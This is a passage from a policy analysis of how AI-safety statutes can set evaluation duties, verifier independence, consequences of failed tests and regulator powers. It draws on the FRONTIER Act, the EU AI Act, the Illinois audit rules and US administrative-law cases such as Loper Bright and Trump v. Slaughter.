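A test result also depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities, which testers call elicitation. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 10% of independent attempts. A tester who allows only one attempt will probably conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. In 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Testers can also give a model better software tools, more time or extra training. If a statute fixed the number of attempts at 20, the test would increasingly underestimate what real attackers could do as models became cheaper to run, because attackers could afford more attempts.

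### A benchmark in a 2025 statute

Suppose a legislature had passed this rule in July 2025, because it worried that a model good at research mathematics could also speed up AI research:

> A developer shall not release a model that scores 60% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4 until the regulator has approved its safeguards.

The best score at the time was about 5%, so legislators might have expected several years to pass before the rule mattered. The test then changed, and by September 2026 a model had scored 97.6%.

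The statute names a test that had 50 problems when the legislature voted. A developer could argue that the corrected set of 43 is a different test and that only the original counts. If the 42% error rate applied equally to Tier 4, and every error made the official answer wrong, a correct answer would be marked wrong on 21 of the original 50 problems. A model that solved everything correctly would then score 58% on the original set and need no approval. It would score 100% on the corrected set, so whether the developer needed approval would depend on which version a court chose.

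If the court chose the corrected set, the regulator would have to approve the safeguards of every leading model, whether or not it was dangerous. The rule would also miss a model that was bad at mathematics but excellent at breaking into computer networks. Fixing either problem would require a new statute.

The other tests would have failed differently. The flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code every time might score only 84%. A rule covering models that score 85% or more could miss that model and cover a weaker one that had memorized the answers. If the rule had instead covered models with a METR time horizon of at least 40 hours (one working week), nobody could have reliably shown in 2026 that a model had reached that threshold.

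### What the statute can fix

The statute can specify when a developer must test. If it requires testing only before release, a company could use an untested model internally for months. ARI therefore defines "deployment" to include internal use, citing evidence that models can reach dangerous capability levels before the public has access to them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, also covers risks from internal use, and its requirements continue after release. If new information undermines an earlier favorable assessment, the outside verifier must report this to the government and the developer within seven days.

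The EU AI Act leaves the choice of test open. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This wording can remain unchanged as testing improves, but someone still has to decide what the state of the art is.

Rules on the tester's independence can last just as long. The engrossed Illinois bill bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act adds access to staff and systems, and requires a verifier to report any material limit on what it could see. A statute should also require access to a version of the model without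 its safeguards. Otherwise the tester may learn only that the model refuses a request, not whether the model could carry it out.

Disclosure rules need someone who can check what the developer leaves out. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation, each developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, and decide what to redact. Khan suggests filing a full version confidentially with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions. The engrossed Illinois bill gives state officials only a redacted audit report, even on request, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives federal officials the complete assessment.

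Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a national registry of AI models in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Developers would confidentially tell the government what tests they ran and what they know about a model's capabilities and risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration.

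### What happens after a failed test

A test has little effect if the developer can ignore the result, so the statute should specify the consequences of failure. Current proposals differ widely on this. Under OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models before release but couldn't block their release. A developer could also release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan notes that Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail.

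The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, falls between these. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

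Allowing release when the agency misses its review deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but cutting the agency's staff would then weaken the law. Banning release until the review is finished would let the agency block a model by doing nothing. The statute could instead allow a limited release after the deadline, with the safeguards that a failed test would require. The developer could then start selling the model but would still have a reason to want the review finished.

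The FRONTIER Act sets a timetable for the steps that follow an assessment. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. By day 30, the developer must send a report, with the verifier's opinion, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

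The bill is less clear about what happens when a serious fault poses no imminent danger. Its verification section sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations such as withholding access or failing to report, but not for leaving a fault uncorrected. The Under Secretary's regulations would determine when correction is mandatory. An official could therefore weaken the most important consequence of finding a fault, so a legislature that wants the duty to correct faults to last should put it in the statute.

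### Compliance and adequacy

An outside examiner can check whether a developer follows its safety framework or whether the framework is good enough. ARI calls the first compliance assurance and the second adequacy assurance. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to asking its model ten cybersecurity questions a year and requires extra safeguards only if the model answers all ten. A developer that asks the questions complies, but its framework is clearly inadequate.

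Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the audits mostly check compliance, an auditor could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but would have little basis for objecting to the ten-question framework.

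The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have had licensed private verifiers check both compliance and adequacy, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that these audits would have taken place twice a year. Under the July bill, large developers need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones also need a licensed verifier to assess adequacy at least every six months. A developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would get no adequacy check, however much it spent on AI, because only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue can count as very large.

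The adequacy check might never start. The duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that can take a client, or later for developers that qualify later. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules, but not for the first license. To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find every part of the applicant's plan adequate to keep risk at an acceptable level. Khan points out that no agreed methods yet exist for measuring loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities, so a careful official might have to reject every applicant. The bill would close this gap if it fixed a latest start date and had government examiners do the work until private ones were ready.

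ARI would start with government examiners. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance work, but they would never judge adequacy, because that judgment affects what the public standards should be. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that expected a model to bring $100 billion in benefits could therefore accept $50 billion in expected losses from catastrophes. How much risk the public should accept for cheaper software is a political question that a private company is poorly placed to answer.

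Examiners need both test results and company records. ARI explains that tests can show that a developer did not respond when its model crossed a threshold, and an inspection can show that the developer never ran the tests.

### Who writes the test

In each arrangement, different people write the tests, and developers have a different way to influence them. Capture happens when a regulator or examiner starts to serve the companies it is meant to control.

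| Arrangement | Who writes the test | How capture could occur |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers, using methods the code describes | Developers help shape the code and choose many of their own tests |
| EU harmonized standards | Committees of European standards bodies | Companies can afford to send more experts to the committees |
| Illinois audits | Developers, in their own frameworks | Developers choose and pay the auditors |
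| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, with the Under Secretary's approval | Developers choose the most lenient verifier |
| ARI blueprint | Developers, subject to the regulator's minimum standards | The regulator relies on developers' expertise when it sets the minimum |

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary and explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from developers, researchers and civil society, and the Commission's AI Office oversaw the process. The code describes kinds of evaluation without requiring a particular benchmark, and developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. It can change without an amendment to the Act, but companies have a say in each new version.

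Harmonized standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. These standards carry more legal weight than the code but can take years to finish, as the missing standards for high-risk systems showed.

Licensed verifiers are meant to adapt faster. Hadfield calls this approach a regulatory market, in which private companies invest in better ways to regulate AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, each license applicant proposes its own benchmarks and a plan for keeping them current, and a verifier can lose its license if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, says the bill "does not freeze a single testing method into statute".

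Competition between verifiers could improve the tests, but it could also reward the verifier that finds the fewest faults. To prevent this, the bill would revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could look as good as a strict one for years. The government would need to repeat some of the tests itself to tell them apart.

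The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules would not be liable even then. Without some protection, companies might be reluctant to take on the work, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners do the same work, and would remove it once the public depends on private verifiers.

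ARI's other safeguards include paying verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, rotating them, and having the government assign a second verifier once the market matures. ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. That limit is hard to apply in a small market, and Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. A verifier whose only clients were those five, each paying the same amount, would get 20% of its revenue from each, so a limit below 20% would require it to find other work. Khan suggests that with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private verification industry.

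Government testing is still open to industry influence. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, and Khan warns that whoever has the most technical knowledge can always influence a body that updates its own standards. Publishing each proposed change and inviting comments would make that influence easier to see, but would also slow updates.

The House arrangements may still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had released a summary of her rewritten bill but not the full text.

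### Citing a technical standard in law

A legislature can avoid writing technical rules by requiring developers to follow a standard that someone else maintains. It then has to choose between a fixed edition and whatever edition is current. For example, a law could require the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage their use of AI, or the latest edition at the time of compliance.

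If a statute cites the 2023 edition of a standard, legislators can read exactly what they are voting for. But when the standards body publishes a better edition, the statute still requires the old one, and a company that follows the new edition may break the law. A statute that names the original FrontierMath set has the same problem.

If the statute cites the standard "as amended", the committee that revises the standard can change a company's legal duties without a vote in the legislature or a decision by any public official. Some committee members may work for companies that the law covers. American state courts have often held that a legislature can't give away its power in this way. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, which a private organization maintained. Other courts have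 allowed such references, especially when the outside body writes its standards mainly for its own purposes, such as accrediting professional schools. Drafters therefore have to check their own state's law.

US federal agencies have less choice. When an agency refers to an outside publication in a regulation, federal rules limit the reference to the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved. Later revisions don't apply until the agency adopts them.

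The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", without naming an edition or a standards body. In financial accounting, that phrase refers to an established set of professional standards. AI safety auditing has nothing comparable yet, so the first auditors will largely decide what the phrase means. The wording avoids explicitly transferring power to a private body, but it gives developers little idea of what an audit will involve.

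A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as having met one of its duties if, among other conditions, it agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. If the EU changed those requirements, what satisfies the Illinois law could change too. The legal objection is weaker here because the developer chooses to be bound, but Illinois still could not stop the EU from weakening them.

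A safer method is to cite a fixed edition of a standard and require the regulator to decide, within six months of each new edition, whether to adopt it. A public official then decides, subject to any legal limits on delegated power. SB 315 does something similar with federal documents that a state agency accepts in place of the Illinois requirements. The agency has to update its guidance if a document is no longer equivalent to or stricter than the Illinois requirements.

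### Dividing one evaluation duty

ARI's blueprint applies this kind of division to quarterly reports on automated AI research. The statute would set broad categories, while regulations would set the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines. The table applies the same division to a duty to test whether a model could carry out a major cyberattack or help someone do so.

| In the statute | In technical rules |
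|---|---|
| The developer shall have each frontier model tested before wide internal use, before release, after any substantial modification, and at least every six months while in use. | What counts as wide internal use or a substantial modification, and when to test more often |
| The tester shall have no financial interest in the developer, and the regulator shall assign the tester. | Qualifications, rotation, fees and limits on revenue from one developer |
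| The tester shall have access to the model with and without its safeguards, and to all relevant staff and records. | Security procedures for handling the model and its data |
| The tester shall try to draw out as much ability as a well-funded attacker could. | Software tools, extra training, computing budget and number of attempts |
| The tests shall measure progress towards a major cyberattack and the strength of the safeguards. | Benchmarks, secret tasks, pass marks and the number of trials, given that n trials without a failure only show a failure rate below about 3/n |
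| The developer shall give the regulator the results of every test run, and publish a summary. | Report format and permitted redactions |
| If a model fails, the developer shall not release it or expand its internal use until the required safeguards pass a new test. A model already in use shall be restricted until then. | The safeguards required at each capability level, and how to restrict a model safely |
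| The regulator shall replace any test that no longer measures the capability. Until it does, a pass on that test doesn't count. | Signs that a test has stopped working, such as leaked answers, scoring errors or top scores by most models |

The requirement in the last row prevents a developer from relying on a worn-out test, but it could also stop releases while the regulator writes a new one. The regulator should therefore keep a second set of secret tasks ready. If Congress leaves all of this to rules that don't exist yet, the duty may have little effect for years. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. The statute should require developers to use the best tests in their own frameworks until the regulator issues its first set.

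## Giving a regulator lawful power to adjust

A developer harmed by a new threshold or test can challenge it in court by arguing that the legislature never gave the regulator power to make the change. The regulator's defense depends on a few words in the statute. In the United States, those words also affect how many months or years the regulator must spend before a change takes effect.

### The steps of an American rulemaking

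Federal agencies are slow to change binding definitions because they have to invite and answer public comments. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites several agencies' estimates of how long this takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration estimates an average of 3.5 years, and the Department of Transportation 1.5. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 5-fold in 1.5 years and 47-fold in 3.5. A lowered compute threshold that was right when the agency began the process would therefore be too high by the time it took effect.

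An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", meaning that following them would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In October 2023, the Commerce Department used this exception to waive the usual 30-day wait before a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China took effect. Van Arsdale and Frazier also describe a 1992 case about weekly limits on the sale of farm goods. The agency had skipped the notice period for decades because nobody could predict the weather and the market a month ahead.

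A regulator that reviews a compute threshold on a fixed schedule would have a weaker claim to good cause, since it knows long in advance that the review is coming. A statutory deadline doesn't create good cause by itself, although a very tight one might. Congress can avoid this dispute by shortening the procedure or authorizing interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them.

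The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules, weighing their costs and benefits and coordinating them with other agencies. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, Congress can exempt a rule from this review, or the office can waive it. Public comment and White House review catch mistakes, so a drafter should shorten them only for changes that can't wait.

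### An unstated power and an express one

For 40 years, U.S. federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when they would have read it differently. This was known as *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Court held that a statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves, and that an ambiguity does not grant the agency power.

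*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses a dispute over electric motors to show what this changes. An energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department issued its own definition, covering motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so it upheld the rule in 2011.

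The department would probably have a harder time now. The law directed it to write standards and testing requirements but did not expressly authorize it to define the term. Unless a judge found that the law implied that power, they would compare the two definitions and choose the one closer to the statute.

A few more words in the energy law would have protected the department. *Loper Bright* accepts that Congress may expressly let an agency give meaning to a statutory term, and cites examples that a drafter can copy. One is a labor law that exempts some workers who look after elderly people, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". If the energy law had used that phrase for small electric motors, the court would have asked only whether the department had stayed within its power and given good reasons, though a rule that called a 500-horsepower motor small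 would still fail.

*After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that this kind of express power never depended on *Chevron*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also accepts in its First Circuit amicus brief in *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* that Congress can delegate the power to define statutory terms. The limits of this power are less certain. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation finds that the cases the Court cited on delegation offer less guidance than lawyers had hoped for.

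An AI statute could easily repeat the energy law's mistake. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If Congress passed that wording without naming anyone to work out the equivalent figure each year, a developer could challenge every figure an agency published.

### Large changes and clear guidance

Even express power may not be enough for a very large change. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in 2022, when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants.

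Suppose Congress requires licenses for frontier models and tells the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update" the technical conditions that identify them. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then switches to a capability test because someone has invented a kind of AI that needs very little compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a court might reject the switch because Congress hadn't clearly approved licensing on such different and less objective grounds. The drafter can reduce this risk by naming capability tests in the statute as a permitted alternative, even if nobody expects to need them soon.

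Congress must also give the agency enough guidance. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress alone, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress can't hand that power to an agency. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to follow and limits to stay within. The most recent major test of the doctrine was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals.

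The statute behind the fund resembles a long-term standard with an adjustable target. It defines the service to be subsidized as an "evolving level" that the commission must set periodically as technology advances. Opponents said this let the commission redefine its own job. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the commission could still subsidize only services that were essential, affordable and already in wide use. The Court noted that a statute guaranteeing everyone a landline would have become obsolete long ago.

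The Court also rejected the idea that Congress must set a number. It reasoned that a hypothetical law letting the commission collect any amount up to $5 trillion would provide hardly any guidance, whereas an instruction to collect a "sufficient" amount rules out both too little and too much. So the limits of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP in the earlier sample clause would help constrain a regulator, but the purpose stated in part (a) would be the clause's main protection in court.

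A Harvard Law Review article on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax". The Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products but gave no guidance on when or why he should. However, the Court expects more guidance when a rule will affect the whole economy, as AI rules might, and the three dissenters in 2025 wanted a stricter test. Clear criteria take little effort to draft and protect the statute if the Court later adopts the dissenters' view.

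Private bodies can help write the rules only if a public agency has the final say. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors. In the 2025 case, a private company calculated how much phone companies should pay into the fund, but the commission appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could change its figures. An AI law that relies on licensed verifiers or standards committees needs similar supervision.

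These doctrines apply to federal agencies. A state law such as California's has to satisfy that state's own constitution and courts.

### Essential elements in European law

The European Union's founding treaties distinguish between a law's lasting choices and its adjustable details. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of that law. The legislature must decide the essential elements itself and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power it delegates.

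The EU's Court of Justice decides which elements are essential. In 2012 it annulled a Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders because the decision gave border guards powers to stop and divert ships. Rules granting such powers involve political choices and affect people's fundamental rights, so only the legislature could make them.

In the AI Act, the 10^25 FLOP figure could plausibly count as a non-essential element. A model above it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the legislature decided that models with those capabilities should have extra duties. The Commission couldn't use its power over the number to abolish the duty to evaluate models. Raising the threshold to 10^30 FLOP might also exceed that power, because the presumption would then cover no models.

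Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission's power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on its use at least nine months before the period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Before adopting a change, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three to six months to object.

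Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but revocation doesn't undo changes already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament then revoked the Commission's power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until the legislature amended the Act. Parliament therefore has to object within the deadline if it wants to stop a particular change.

Congress can't copy this arrangement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not cancel an executive decision by a vote of one house. It has to pass a new law, which the president can veto. Congress therefore has to rely more heavily on the limits it writes into the original law.

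### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

A regulator with lawful power may still use it to please whoever is in office. For most of the 20th century, Congress tried to prevent this by putting some agencies under commissions whose members served fixed terms. The president could dismiss these members only for misconduct or neglect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five members with seven-year terms. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

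In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the president and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.

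A federal AI commission that set thresholds and fined developers would do the same things, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect dozens of existing agencies. The ruling would affect the FRONTIER Act less, because the act gives the power to adjust thresholds to an Under Secretary of Commerce rather than to an independent commission.

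The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about the president's attempt to dismiss a Fed governor. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the early national banks. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration hadn't let the governor argue her case. According to Ballotpedia, the vote was five to four, and the governor keeps her job while the lawsuit continues. On either reading, an AI regulator founded in 2027 couldn't claim a history like the Fed's.

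*Slaughter* also creates a risk for drafters. When the Court finds a protection from dismissal unconstitutional, it usually removes that protection and leaves the rest of the statute in force. Legislators who agreed to a powerful AI commission only because it would be independent could end up with an equally powerful one under the president's control. Taking the power back would require a new law, which the president would have strong reason to veto. A bill that includes such a protection should therefore specify what happens if a court strikes it down. For example, the commission could keep its power to collect reports but lose its power to change thresholds.

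### Advising and deciding

The ruling allows for independent bodies that don't exercise executive power. The U.S. Supreme Court said Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. An office that measured what AI models can do and reported to Congress could probably have members the president can't dismiss.

| Protection | Agency that makes binding rules | Office that only advises Congress |
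|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Allowed, but the president can end them early | Allowed |
| Dismissal only for misconduct or neglect | Almost certainly unconstitutional | Probably allowed |
| Funding from a levy on developers | Allowed | Allowed, but an agency would have to collect the levy |
| Minimum attendance or a large majority for decisions | Allowed, but it slows every change | Allowed, but it matters less |
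| Published advice | The agency can be required to answer it | The office writes it |

A regulator can ignore the adviser, but this is harder if the law requires it to respond to the advice. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt it and, if not, why. British ministers must also give reasons if they don't follow the Climate Change Committee's advice on a carbon budget. If an AI regulator had a similar duty, a developer or campaign group suing over a weak threshold could use the adviser's evidence, and a court could ask whether the regulator's response made sense.

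Congress could go further and let the advice take effect unless the regulator rejects it in time. Under the phone subsidy fund, the commission has 14 days to change the figure that the private company helped to calculate, after which the figure legally counts as approved. But the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this arrangement partly because the company was subordinate to the commission. Letting advice become law by default would be harder to defend in court if the adviser were truly independent.

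An adviser also needs access to the models. If it ordered a developer to hand one over, a court might decide that the adviser was executing the law. It is safer for the regulator to demand access and for the statute to require the regulator to share everything with the adviser.

Separate funding also protects a regulator from a hostile budget committee. Federal banking agencies fund themselves by charging banks, and the Supreme Court pointed to these charges in 2025 when it upheld the phone subsidy fund. An AI law could likewise charge large developers to cover the cost of testing their models.

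Such funding gives an agency only limited protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, but in early 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, requested no money for one quarter. A few months later, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

Voting rules offer some protection inside a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a large majority for decisions. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to change a threshold, and a president dismissed the two members from the other party, the remaining three couldn't change it. That would prevent a partisan change, but also stop the commission from adjusting the threshold in response to a new danger.

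The European Commission adjusts the EU's AI Act. Its members serve five-year terms, and the treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but national leaders can't dismiss a commissioner over a threshold they dislike.

### The democratic objection

Many people think that officials shouldn't have this kind of protection. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Pacific Legal Foundation, 2026), Caruso complains that protected officials could set policy for millions of people "with no meaningful check on their power". The majority in *Slaughter* similarly argued that if the president controls the regulator, voters know whom to blame for a bad decision and can vote him out. The majority added that officials who don't answer to the president often come to depend on Congress,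 so they don't escape politics.

Defenders of independence can reply that voters also chose the legislature that set the standard. A president who weakens the standard through a regulator changes a law that he couldn't persuade Congress to amend. Voters could punish him, but they may not learn for years that the change was dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of her dissent, Justice Sotomayor also argued that independent agencies have existed since 1887 and that Congress might not have created such powerful agencies if they weren't independent.

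The objection is much stronger against some decisions than others. Experts have no special claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. But whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question, and electing the people who answer it doesn't make the answer more accurate. This favors letting the legislature set the acceptable risk, an independent office measure what models can do, and an accountable official use both to set the threshold.

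*Slaughter* also strengthens the case for limiting changes in both directions, because an American regulator's bias may now reverse whenever the presidency changes hands.

### Rewriting a defective clause

President Biden's revoked executive order is the source of the phrase "define, and thereafter update". A bill that borrowed it might read:

> The Secretary shall define, and thereafter update as needed, the technical conditions that determine which AI models this Act covers.

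The clause does give an express power, so it would probably survive *Loper Bright*. But it states no purpose and sets no limits, so a court might find too little guidance. It doesn't say whether "technical conditions" include capabilities. It also leaves the Secretary with the ordinary procedure, which could take years. A sounder version would be:

> (a) "Frontier model" means a foundation model that meets the conditions the Secretary sets by regulation.
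>
> (b) The Secretary shall choose conditions that cover models able to contribute materially to catastrophic harm and, as far as practicable, exclude other models.
>
> (c) The conditions may refer to training compute, inference compute, development spending, measured capabilities or any other technical property. The Secretary may replace one kind of condition with another, even if this brings a large part of the industry under the Act.
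>
> (d) The conditions shall cover every foundation model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. They shall not cover a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP unless tests show that it has exceeded a capability threshold.
>
> (e) The Secretary shall allow 30 days for comments on a proposed change and publish a final decision within the next 60 days. No other executive review may delay the decision.
>
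> (f) If tests show that a model outside the conditions could contribute materially to catastrophic harm, the Secretary may cover it and similar models immediately and take comments afterwards. This coverage lapses after 180 days unless the Secretary confirms it under (e).
>
> (g) With each decision, the Secretary shall publish a reply to the latest recommendations of the Office of AI Measurement, which reports to Congress.

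Part (a) supplies the express power that the energy law lacked. Parts (b) and (d) give the policy and the limits that the nondelegation doctrine requires. The second sentence of (c) is meant to satisfy the major questions doctrine. Companies would fight that sentence hardest, because it means the law may one day cover products that nobody has invented yet.

If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by only about a quarter during the 90 days in (e). Small organizations may struggle to comment in 30 days, and a rushed rule is more likely to contain errors that lead a court to send it back. Part (e) also can't make the Secretary independent. The president could skip any formal review, tell the Secretary what to decide, and dismiss a Secretary who refuses. The limits in (d) would still bind them both, and (g) would require the Secretary to explain the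 decision publicly.

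## Setting the review cycle and covering the time between reviews

The rewritten clause limits how long the Secretary may take to decide, but it doesn't require a decision at any particular time. A legislature also has to set how often the regulator must review its thresholds and tests, and what officials may do if a danger appears between reviews.

### How much can change within one cycle

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the length of tasks that models complete half the time, as measured by METR, doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar rate for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Doubling every four months means doubling three times a year, or growing by a factor of 2^(3t) in t years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a slower doubling time of about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The last row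 of the table shows a hypothetical slowdown.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 35-fold | 380-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |

These figures extrapolate a trend and are not a forecast. If models can handle 16-hour tasks today, five years of doubling every four months would bring them to tasks that take one person about 260 working years. No existing test could measure that, and the trend may break long before then. The ability to do longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into greater danger. But even at the seven-month rate, a regulator that set its tests three years ago would now be supervising models very different from the ones it had in mind.

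The evidence behind a rule also gets older than the review cycle suggests. If new rules take effect every R years, and each set relies on evidence the regulator gathered L years earlier, that evidence is R + L years old by the time the next set replaces it. California's Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year, and a new definition could take effect about a year after each report. The evidence behind a definition could therefore be two years old by the time it is replaced, enough time for 64-fold growth at the four-month doubling rate or 11-fold growth at the seven-month rate.

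Federal rules could rest on even older evidence. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its coverage thresholds at least every two years and a 180-day wait before any change, so the evidence behind a threshold could be two and a half years old even if the rest of the process took no time. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives mandates a yearly review of the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. But if each change took 18 months, the Department of Transportation's average, the next review would begin before the last one had produced a rule. Cutting a year from the procedure would reduce the maximum age of the evidence as much as cutting a year from the review cycle, and it would require fewer staff.

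Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. It can change the compute threshold at any time but has no deadline for reconsidering it. Five-year periods suit the UK's carbon budgets because power plants and cars last for decades, whereas tests of AI models have stopped being useful within about a year.

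### Five-year reviews of air quality

The longest-running test of periodic review is the American system of limits on outdoor air pollution. The Clean Air Act fixes the health standard in statute but lets the EPA change the numerical limits, which must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Amendments in 1977 required the EPA to review each limit at least every five years, with advice from an independent committee of scientists.

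In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles, and trucking companies and other businesses sued. A lower court ruled that the Act, as the EPA read it, gave the agency too little guidance. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and found that this limited the agency's discretion enough. It also held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits. A few words from 1970 could therefore support a limit on fine particles, which the EPA first regulated separately in 1997.

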